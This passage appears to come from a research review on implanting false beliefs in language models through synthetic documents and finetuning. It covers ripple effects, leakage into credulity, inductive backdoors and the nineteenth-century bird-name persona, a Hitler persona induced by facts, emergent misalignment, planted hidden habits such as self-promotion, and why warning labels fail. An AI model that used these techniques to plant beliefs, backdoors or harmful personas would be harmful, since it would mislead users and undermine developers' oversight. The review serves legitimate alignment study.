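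*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which can differ from the connections a person would draw. This is consistent with how ROME calculates its edits. Researchers have since tried to spread changes to related facts deliberately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) works on an edit's neighbourhood of related facts as a whole, and it cites ChainEdit, a method that follows chains of logical rules. Any such method requires first deciding which facts belong in the neighbourhood or the chain.

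### Related beliefs after training on documents

Synthetic documents might spread a change to related beliefs better than an edit does, because they can discuss a claim from many angles. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. It used three of Slocum and colleagues' egregious claims: the false baking advice, the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim, the researcher had a language model write 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated controls, then checked them by hand. One statement for the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

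The researcher then used a linear probe to score each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true), before and after SDF. The table gives the average scores.

| False claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
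| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics depends on place | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 3B model, the consequences rose for all three claims, but the controls moved as well. In the 8B model, the controls moved less, and the consequences rose only for the claim about mathematics. The change seems to have spread less in the larger model, but two models from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

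The claim about mathematics is the most like a framework of the three because it affects a whole subject. It was also the only one that clearly spread in both models. That may be because it had the most documents (80,000, compared with 60,000 for the planet and 40,000 for the baking advice), so the result is only weak evidence about how whole theories would spread.

Some of the spread in the 3B model may have been a general drift towards "true" rather than a change of belief. If a statement becomes more credible, its negation should become less credible by about the same amount. For the baking advice, the credibility of the consequences rose by 0.27, while that of their negations fell by only 0.06. Plainly false statements on other subjects, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18.

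The study found this blurring in every model trained on false claims. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to 0.78 after the baking documents, 0.73 after the planet documents and 0.67 after the mathematics documents. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged. The researcher concludes that false facts in particular make true and false statements harder to separate. However, training on mathematics problems without implanting a false claim lowered the gap to 0.75, a larger drop than the baking documents caused, so a change of subject matter or style may explain some of the effect.

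Related statements with scores near 0 or 1 also moved more than those in the middle. Some of this is expected from any noisy measurement, since a score near 0 can hardly go anywhere but up. But the controls showed no such pattern, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

### Telling real things from invented ones

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from asking models whether things exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

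belief that it is real = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

Tavoxidine is a made-up name. The researchers averaged this number over several wordings, then subtracted the average for made-up things from the average for real ones, such as penicillin. A model that distinguishes them perfectly scores 100, and one that cannot tell them apart scores 0.

Qwen3-14B scored 87.3 before training and 67.4 after SDF on a false fact, averaged over five such facts. The score fell further, to 31.4, when the documents were meant to give the model a hidden habit, such as promoting itself, and described invented organisations. After that training, the model's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%.

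Sutradhar and Roger used the same measure on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one false fact. They paired every invented thing with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average separation fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models' confidence in real things hardly changed. Their average belief in the invented things, however, rose from 0.008 to 0.343. (A variant of SDF that supplies the false fact in the prompt kept the separation at 0.842.)

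A false fact about Apple's founding has no bearing on whether orrenite exists, so this is leakage. One plausible cause is that synthetic documents present many invented researchers and institutes as real. A model trained on them may become more likely to accept any unfamiliar name. A corpus of genuine phlogiston treatises might cause less leakage, since most of the people and materials in them existed.

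The two available measures give different results about what exactly goes wrong. When Nutter and colleagues used linear probes on Qwen3-14B instead of next-word predictions, the separation between real and made-up things also shrank, but mainly because real things scored as less real. Their average score fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

The timing of the training also matters. Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF on a finished model interferes with what the model learned during assistant training. They tried midtraining, which puts the documents after general pretraining but before assistant training. Belief in made-up things was then only 5 points higher than in a comparison model that never saw the documents. They also trained LoRA matrices on the pretrained model and added them to the finished one, a method they call grafting. For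 the five false facts, grafting left the separation at 80.5.

Grafting also implanted the facts a little less strongly than ordinary SDF, with a belief score of 82 compared with 93. Weaker belief does not explain the benefit, because when the researchers stopped ordinary SDF early, at a belief score of 84, the separation was only 60.3. A model can therefore learn a false fact without becoming as credulous about other claims as it does under ordinary SDF.

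### Which beliefs ought to give way

Orrenite is an easy case because the false fact has nothing to do with it. For related beliefs, the right answer is often unclear. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same after he gains a brother, Carminowe. But they also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and under that rule Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's mother. The false claim alone doesn't settle which is right, because Carminowe could be another son of Prince's mother, or a half-brother, or Prince could have had a different mother all along.

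Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty affects the whole field. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise beliefs that conflict with new information. In a classic theory, the person gives up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify them. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but that helps only when it is clear which world is more similar.

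It is harder to decide which other beliefs should change when the new claim is more drastic. If the Moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and tell the public it was rock? Such claims are the hardest test of an editing method, but nobody can specify the correct answers for scoring it.

The consequences of even a well-defined claim depend on what else the believer believes, so a surprising answer from an edited model might be a mistake or a reasonable inference from its other beliefs. Edits also come without context. The sentence "The Space Needle is in London" doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower or it was never in Seattle, and it includes no reason to trust the claim. Hase and colleagues add that a model which imitates many authors may have no single set of beliefs to revise.

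A test can still require consistency without insisting on one particular answer. For example, it could accept either nationality for Obama as long as the model gives Trudeau the same one.

Hase and colleagues took another approach and built a world in which the right answers were known. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about people and things from Wikidata. In this world some facts made others more likely, so that where people studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers could then calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after an edit:

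P(politician) = Σ P(politician | school) × P(school)

The sum includes every school the person might have attended. One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. By this calculation, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

The model learned the new school but did not change the occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question, it learned the edited fact every time but answered the related question correctly only 1% of the time, compared with 97% before the edits. Facts about other people hardly changed. The model was tiny and had not learned even basic logic, so a larger one might do better. But the change did not spread even though the test questions were unambiguous, so ambiguous questions cannot be the only reason edits seem to fail.

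### Whether a framework settles the matter

A detailed theory removes much of the ambiguity because it specifies which beliefs should change. "Metals contain phlogiston" leaves open why a burnt metal gains weight. In Cavendish's version of the theory, the metal gains weight because its phlogiston turns oxygen into water, which stays in the calx. Documents could explain this for magnesium and leave out zinc. A model that had learned the theory should then be able to answer that zinc calx contains water, which follows from the documents but differs from modern chemistry.

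No framework settles every question, however. Cavendish's chemistry leaves open how to explain the periodic table or a modern battery. A universe context could supply these answers, but then the model would not have to work them out. The best test questions have answers that the documents determine but do not state.

A detailed universe context also does not guarantee that the trained model will be coherent. Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write a universe context for each false fact, with five to eight paragraphs and six to ten key facts. They report that most of the models they trained this way could not maintain a consistent version of that world. Many of the false facts were arbitrary, such as Bill Gates founding Apple in 1995, so the surrounding story had to be made up too. For phlogiston, much of that story already exists in the writings of chemists who accepted the theory.

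## How old bird names led a model to act as if it were the nineteenth century

A reader can usually tell roughly when an undated phlogiston treatise was written. A model trained on such treatises might therefore learn the period along with the chemistry. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a period from much less. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges in which the user asked for the name of a bird species, always in the same words, and the assistant replied with a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use.

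After three passes through these exchanges, the model acted as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and, when asked, said the United States has 38 states. That was true from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already decades old, so the model's answers do not seem to come from a single year. Betley and colleagues suggest that its new persona could be a mixture of characters and habits that share only the century.

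Unlike a rejected scientific theory, a list of old bird names explains nothing and makes no false claims. The experiment still matters for rejected theories because a small sample of a period's vocabulary changed the model's answers about technology and politics. Text from a period when scientists accepted a theory might have the same effect, whatever it teaches the model about the theory itself.

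Two other datasets changed GPT-4.1 in ways that matched their content, so narrow training probably doesn't simply make a model old-fashioned. When the researchers finetuned the model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When they trained it to name only Israeli dishes, it took Israel's side on political questions. They also repeated some of the experiments on a range of open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

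### Earlier work on out-of-context reasoning

The bird-name model had to infer the century from the names without any document that connected the two. Researchers had been studying this kind of out-of-context reasoning for about two years, starting with easier cases.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested whether models would act on descriptions they had seen only in training. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. To pass, the model had to reply in German to an English question addressed to Pangolin. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, against about 2% for an untrained one. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it scored 17%.

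Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave the model only scattered evidence, without a description. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and hidden cities labelled with a number, such as "City 50337". One training example puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which leaves a circle of possible locations. Several distances together identify it as Paris. After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time.

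*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to always choose the risky option could then describe themselves as risky, so they had inferred something about themselves. The bird-name experiment goes further, because the model changed its behaviour on questions that had no visible connection to the training data, and the researchers never asked it to identify a hidden fact.

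Treutlein and colleagues called this kind of inference unreliable, and later work supports them. The closest test to identifying an author is in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which describes teaching models about invented chatbots and then testing whether they could infer which chatbot had produced some example text in their training data. GPT-4o could do this for some behaviours but not others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing it.

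Chance also affects how a model generalizes from finetuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares small models that differ only in the random seed used in pretraining. The models were finetuned on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among ten models with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% among ten with 410 million. If the same holds for larger models, two developers could train on the same historical corpus and get models that draw different conclusions from it.

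### Why an era and not a rule about birds

Betley and colleagues explain their result by comparing three ways the model could behave after training. It could remain a modern assistant, adopt a nineteenth-century persona, or use old names for birds and stay modern about everything else. In Bayesian terms, the probability of each hypothesis H given the training data D is

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

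where P(H) is the prior, or how readily the model would have adopted that behaviour before it saw the data.

The data quickly rule out an ordinary modern assistant as the speaker. If a nineteenth-century speaker is 100 times as likely as a modern assistant to use each old name, each exchange multiplies the odds in favour of the nineteenth century by 100, and ten exchanges multiply them by 10²⁰.

But a rule that covers only birds predicts the training replies just as well:

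P(D | nineteenth century) ≈ P(D | old names for birds only)

The 208 exchanges therefore don't change the odds between these two hypotheses. If the nineteenth-century persona was ten times as likely as the alternative before them, it is still ten times as likely afterward, so any difference in probability comes from the prior.

Betley and colleagues think GPT-4.1's prior favours acting as if it were the nineteenth century over using old names only for birds. The model was trained on many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and presumably none by anyone who speaks that way only when naming birds. The researchers also fine-tuned it briefly and with LoRA, which probably left it close to what it could already represent. They cite related work by Turner and colleagues on malicious medical advice, in which a model that gave harmful answers only about medicine needed a larger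 change to its weights to fit the training data equally well than one that was harmful in general. They propose the same measurement for the bird names.

This explanation came after the result, and a different result might have seemed just as natural. All the training requests used the same words, so a model could easily have learned to give old names only in response to that request. Predicting such effects is hard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a frontier language model 86%, where guessing would have given 50%.

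There is some independent support for the part of the explanation that concerns P(D | H). Ye and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with ordinary training data and an instruction describing some trait. It gives each response y to a prompt x the score

log p(y | instruction, x) − log p(y | x)

and keeps the responses with the highest scores. This is nearly the same comparison as in the bird-name explanation, since it measures how much more probable a response becomes if the speaker has the trait. Each response may be only weakly connected to the trait, but training on many of them can pass it on. However, Ye and colleagues found that the method worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours, and living in another century is closer to the second kind.

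The Israeli food experiment also suggests that the model adopted a broad concept. When Betley and colleagues split the trained model's activations into more interpretable parts, the parts related to Israel in general had become more active, but those related to Israeli food had not.

Another possible explanation does without personas. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, propose a geometric account of why training on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour. Since every prompt uses the same weights, a small training step on a reply y to a prompt x changes the log-probability of another reply y′ to another prompt x′ by roughly

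η ∇log p(y′ | x′) · ∇log p(y | x)

where η is the size of the step and each ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights most increases that reply's probability. If the weight changes that favour old bird names also happen to favour "38 states", training on the names makes that answer more likely.

The two accounts could both be true, because a persona might consist of many replies whose probabilities rise and fall together. Research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour, has found support for both. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features for a "toxic persona" that drive the effect, while *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the effect is strongest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts. For the bird names, the persona account predicts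 that a model that gets the number of states wrong will also tend to get inventions and politics wrong, in ways that suit the same period. Overlap between individual replies could produce much less consistent errors.

A reader of the paper suggested a good test of the prior, which is to mix ordinary present-day answers to other questions into the training data. These answers would be unlikely from a nineteenth-century speaker but not from a model that uses old names only for birds. If each answer shifted the odds by the same factor of 100, two would outweigh a prior that favoured the nineteenth century by 1,000 to one. If the model needed hundreds of these answers, either the rule about birds would have to be very hard for it to learn or the Bayesian description would be wrong.

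### The same names in a prompt

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether putting the examples in the prompt can produce the same changes without finetuning. Up to 90 bird names had essentially no effect on the model's persona, and the same was true of the German city names and the Israeli dishes.

Other material worked well. The researchers used harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler that didn't name him, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts and did so almost every time after 15. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at about 90%. Both models also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions.

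Berczi and colleagues argue that prompts and finetuning act on the same belief about which character the model is. They suggest that the bird names failed in prompts because, unlike biographical facts, they don't identify a coherent and well-known character. But the bird names did produce a persona when Betley and colleagues used them for finetuning, so the lack of such a character can't be the whole reason.

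The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Three passes through 208 exchanges give the model 624 examples, about seven times as many as the longest prompt. A narrow rule may also be easier to follow in a prompt. A model with 90 old bird names in its prompt can continue the pattern for birds and answer other questions normally, whereas finetuning has to store the pattern in weights that the model uses for everything. Treutlein and colleagues found a similar contrast with the hidden cities. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the city when they put up to 200 distances in the prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning.

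With the biographical facts about Hitler, Llama changed most easily, followed by Qwen3 Next 80B and then gpt-oss-120b. We would expect such differences if the effect depends on how easily each model can adopt a given persona. They are weak evidence about the nineteenth-century behavior, though, because developers train models not to sound like Hitler and have no similar reason to train them not to sound Victorian.

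Ye and colleagues' results suggest that such effects don't require a sophisticated model. They built an automatic search for datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect, and one of the behaviours they studied was acting as if it were the nineteenth century. The search tested each candidate dataset, usually about 150 exchanges, on a model with only 1.7 billion weights. It produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, and many also worked on larger models and other model families. The small model is unlikely to have worked out anything elaborate about where its training data came from. Learned associations between words, topics and periods seem a more likely cause, although the search selected datasets because they worked on that model.

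How far a change spreads also depends on the persona the model has during training and, at least for some personas, on which layers are trained. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports training behaviours under opening instructions that each gave the model a different persona. A behaviour spread further when that persona was closer to the model's default one, and earlier finetuning could widen the spread even if it had taught something else. Training on the same 208 exchanges might therefore affect other conversations less if an opening instruction told the model to play a character very unlike its default persona. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that an unsafe persona spread more when training changed only the earlier layers, but a flattering one spread about equally either way.

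### A changed belief, a persona or a guess about the author

A model that answers "38 states" may have come to represent that number as true. This would be leakage, since the names of birds have no bearing on the number of states. Or the model may still represent the number as 50 but speak as someone from 1880. It may also have reasonably inferred that replies full of old names come from someone in the nineteenth century. That inference would explain the answer, but it could have led to either a changed belief or a persona.

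The inference would be only partly correct. The names come from the nineteenth century, but modern researchers chose them, and the exchanges are formatted as chats with an AI assistant. A careful reader who saw 208 such replies might conclude that the assistant had an odd policy of using old names for birds.

Truth probes and challenges would help show whether the bird-name model's beliefs changed or it is mostly playing a part. It could resemble either of two other cases. The historical characters that Sturgeon and colleagues trained more lightly were mostly playing a part, but those models were tested with a standing instruction giving their identity, which the bird-name model lacked. Emergent misalignment, which also comes from narrow data with no named character, raised the probe scores of some false statements by 0.28, more than five times the rise for those characters.

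A persona that disappears as soon as the prompt contradicts it is probably shallow. Berczi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 finetuned on 90 facts about Hitler, by filling the prompt with answers that a normal AI assistant would give. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the normal answers undid 68% of the damage to its behaviour. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the normal answers undid only 14% of the damage. The persona had become hard to dislodge, which makes simple play-acting less likely but doesn't show that the model had new beliefs about the world.

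The researchers also noticed that models given the facts in a prompt often recognised what the user was doing. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a person's profile. The researchers accept that personas produced by prompts are largely role-play, but their early experiments suggest that finetuned personas are more often what the philosopher David Chalmers calls "realized", meaning that the model has taken on the character and is not merely acting it.

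A different experiment could test whether the model's new behaviour comes from a guess about who is speaking. In each training exchange, the user would ask for the name that a Victorian naturalist would have used. Any speaker could then correctly give the old name, so the answer would be no evidence about who the assistant is. If the behaviour came from that guess, it should largely disappear. If it came from overlap in the weights between old bird names and other old-fashioned answers, more of it should survive. Betley and colleagues expect that explaining the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, a method called inoculation prompting, would reduce the harmful effects of their datasets, but they did not test this. The method also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to guard against.

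Ye and colleagues' datasets offer another way to test whether the model acts as if it were the nineteenth century because it recognises a nineteenth-century author. If training data with nothing old-fashioned in it can produce the same behaviour, that explanation is unlikely. But the frontier model succeeded at predicting the effects, so the datasets may contain clues that people miss.

The model's activations might also show which concept the training strengthened. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning leaves a bias in a model's activations that researchers can interpret even when the model reads random text. In the bird-name model, a bias mostly about birds would suggest that its odd answers about the telegraph were a side effect, while a bias about the nineteenth century would favour a persona or an inference about the period as the explanation.

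The evidence currently best supports the explanation that the model adopted a persona through its existing associations with the period. This explains why the model's behaviour matched the content of each dataset, without assuming that the model lost any modern knowledge.

The bird-name result complicates any experiment that trains a model on genuine historical texts. A model trained on phlogiston treatises might explain the dying mouse by saturated air only because the treatises had led it to speak as an eighteenth-century chemist. Qwen's shift towards the frame of premodern astronomy, and much less towards its stance, could have a similar cause. Questions about kings, money and transport would show whether the model had adopted the whole period as well as its chemistry. Synthetic documents in modern prose would largely avoid the problem. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment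 and ask the bird-name model how light crosses empty space. If it answered that waves travel through the aether, it would be using a rejected theory that its finetuning data never mentioned.

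## False theories marked as false or supplied only in the prompt

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that labeling training documents as false mostly fails to keep a language model from believing them, an effect they named Negation Neglect. People, by contrast, can read about the phlogiston theory in a history of chemistry without believing it, because the book makes clear that the theory is wrong. The study's documents described invented events, not scientific theories, but anyone who wants a model to know what a rejected theory says without believing it faces the same problem.

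### Documents with warnings attached

The researchers made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. As in ordinary SDF, a language model wrote thousands of varied documents that presented each claim as true. The researchers then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was made up and nobody should believe it. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion weights, for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions.

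| What the model had read | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings and corrections, in training | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The warnings lowered the model's belief in the claims by less than four percentage points. The model could interpret the warnings, since it rejected most of the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either.

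Corrections that gave the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more, but belief still reached 39.9% and was highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim worked best. When new documents treated a claim as a myth, with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

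The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model denied this when answering open questions but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. The figure fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, so most of the remaining "belief" was an association between his name and the word "dentist".

Other labels were no better than warnings at preventing belief. The researchers tried four more kinds on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including one marking the story as fiction and one putting its chance of being true at 3%. With each kind, average belief rose from 12.0% to more than 97%. They also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond like this. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the bad behaviour about as often as when it was trained without the warnings,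 though this was not true of some other models.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found the same effect in Qwen3-8B by counting how often the model's answers identified a claim as fictional. For the Sheeran claim, the rate was 22% whether the model was trained on documents with warnings or on the same documents without them.

How a text presents a rejected theory may therefore matter a great deal. A phlogiston treatise with a modern preface disowning it resembles the documents with warnings, so the preface would probably have little effect. A history that explains in each passage what the chemists got wrong is closer to the documents with denials inside sentences. Much historical writing falls between the two because it attributes claims without denying them, as in "Stahl held that metals contain phlogiston". Mayne and colleagues' main tests do not establish how well attribution alone would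 work.

### Why the warnings have so little effect

Call the warning *w* and the story that follows it *s*. Training on the document lowers

−log p(w) − log p(s | w)

The second term depends only on how well the model predicts the story when the warning comes first. It does not constrain the model's answers about Sheeran in a conversation without the warning. A model can therefore predict the text equally well whether it treats the story as true or has only learned how such documents usually continue.

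Mayne and colleagues tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers that did not endorse it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to reject the claim. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, as it did when they trained without the questions. They then continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

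So a model can learn the documents and disbelieve them, but further training moves it away from that state. The researchers conclude that models have a built-in tendency to represent the claims as true. In the case of the old bird names, the training data also fitted two explanations equally well, and some property of the model determined which one it learned.

The researchers do not explain where the tendency comes from. Penman suggests that the warning may have too few tokens compared with the story. But warnings around every relevant sentence took up much more of the text and worked no better. A denial inside the sentence changes the words that the model learns to predict after "Ed Sheeran" to "did not win".

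In a short additional experiment, Mayne and colleagues prevented the model from taking up the claim at all by putting a paragraph describing it in a user's message and making the whole document the assistant's reply. They did not train the model to predict the paragraph. One plausible reason this worked is that the model could already predict much of the document from the paragraph, so storing the claim in its weights would have done little to improve its predictions.

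### Changing the calculation instead of the text

Penman's own remedy changes the training step instead of adding a warning to the documents. In ordinary finetuning, the prediction error produces a gradient at each layer, which sets the direction in which the LoRA matrices A and B change. Penman's module, Goggles, is a set of small networks that use the layer's input, the gradient and the LoRA matrices' current contribution to compute a correction, which is added to the gradient.

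To train the module, Penman first gave Qwen3-8B documents with a statement that they were fiction, and recorded its answers to questions about them. The module then learned to steer finetuning so that a model trained on the same documents without the statement would give similar answers. The trained module could then be used on new documents without further changes.

On four tests, models finetuned through the module identified the claims as fictional in 76% to 94% of their answers, compared with 0% to 22% for models trained on written warnings. The module-trained models still learned what the documents contained. An answer could give the strength of an invented polymer and add that neither the polymer nor its discoverer exists, roughly as a historian can explain phlogiston without believing in it. But the result covers only one small model and short invented stories, and a label such as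 "accepted in 1770 and later abandoned" would need its own module.

### Harry Potter and retracted papers

Models are pretrained on a great deal of fiction, yet they correctly describe Harry Potter as fictional. Readers of the Negation Neglect results objected that if labels had no effect, models would routinely mistake fiction for fact. Perhaps negation neglect occurs only in finetuning.

One of the researchers replied that many web documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which states directly what the story is and so does more than label it. In an informal test, the researchers trained a model on equal numbers of documents that supported a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. The model's belief in the more outlandish claims ended near 0%. Krestnikov's small models had no preference between two consistent answers that appeared equally often, so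 prior knowledge probably explains the difference. A model that reads both phlogiston treatises and modern chemistry may easily decide between them, even if labels on the treatises have no effect.

The researchers acknowledged that the training settings might matter. They used LoRA with a higher learning rate than is used in pretraining, and every document in a run concerned the same claim. Changing the LoRA rank made no difference up to 64, but they did not train all of a model's weights or spread the documents through pretraining. In pretraining, a false story appears among many texts that contradict it, so a model that treated the story as true everywhere would predict those texts badly. This is a good reason to expect weaker effects in pretraining, but nobody has run the experiment.

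Another possibility is that models have rarely seen documents annotated this way and have not learned how to use the annotations. The researchers tried to teach this on a small scale, with mixed to negative results.

A model can sometimes recognise fiction without any label. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model, on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film, such as *San Andreas*. Warnings did not make this noticeably more common. The model may have needed an existing story to attribute the earthquake to, and the Sheeran claim has none. Phlogiston has an obvious place in the history of chemistry, so a model might separate it from modern science more easily than it separates an invented Olympic result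 from real ones.

Retracted papers are the closest natural example in science, because publishers often leave the text online with a notice at the top. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but said the paper was retracted when asked about the paper itself. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating a scientific claim that later work had overturned. Such cases are consistent with Negation Neglect but are weak evidence for it, because the training data may also include copies of a paper from before its retraction and articles that discuss its findings.

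### Learning which sources to trust

A label might work better if a model had already learned what it implies. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with labels that had no meaning of their own. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

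The first stage included definitions of the aliases and questions about the people, with answers. Each definition began with one of two random strings as a source tag. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag were always wrong. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag.

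Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned from the first stage which one was reliable.

The researchers also tested tags that were sometimes wrong. When a tag matched a source's reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the other evidence. This could be a problem with historical science, because a model that had learned to trust Priestley's measurements might trust his chemistry too.

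The researchers could not explain why, when they asked directly for a person's name, a tag that was new to the model led to better answers than the reliable one. They suspect that the first stage brings the weights to a point where learning from a reliable definition also helps with the matching questions. The gradients support this, since they pointed in more similar directions for definitions with the reliable tag.

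In a smaller test without the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as tags and found that even an ordinary negation had only a partial effect. The model was better at naming a person after "is" than after "is not", but no better at answering questions about the person's attributes, such as their country.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) report in *Physics of Language Models* that source labels can also affect what a model stores. When training texts began with a web domain such as wikipedia.org, models retained much more knowledge from the useful texts. In both studies, the label was informative about something else in the training data. The warnings in Mayne and colleagues' documents were not informative in this way, because nothing else in the training depended on whether Sheeran had won. This may be why the warnings had less effect, and why Slocum and colleagues found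 that citing prestigious institutions in synthetic documents made no difference.

For a phlogiston corpus, this suggests adding text in which the label matters, such as treatises labelled as eighteenth-century chemistry alongside modern laboratory reports whose results contradict them. Training would then favor treating the two kinds of text differently.

### Tags that control when a claim comes up

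Slocum and colleagues put a tag in front of their synthetic documents to stop a trained model from mentioning an implanted claim in unrelated conversations, without weakening its belief in the claim.

The problem was sometimes severe. A model trained on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might bring up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. Slocum and colleagues think the model learns to expect the subject everywhere because so many of its training documents are about it. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem. Adding the tag reduced it further, provided they masked the tag so that the model saw it but did not learn to predict it. The model could then learn to expect the subject only after the tag.

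The researchers told models without these measures that they had recently learned something false, and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when asked for something true. The subject was easy for them to recall, but their answers don't show that they had recognised the claim as false. With web pages and the masked tag, models could hardly identify the subject from a single question.

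However, the models still used the claims when tested in ordinary conversations without the tag, so the tag does not limit the belief to tagged contexts. Compartmentalization would require a model to return to its earlier belief when the tag is absent, but this method only makes the model less likely to raise the subject.

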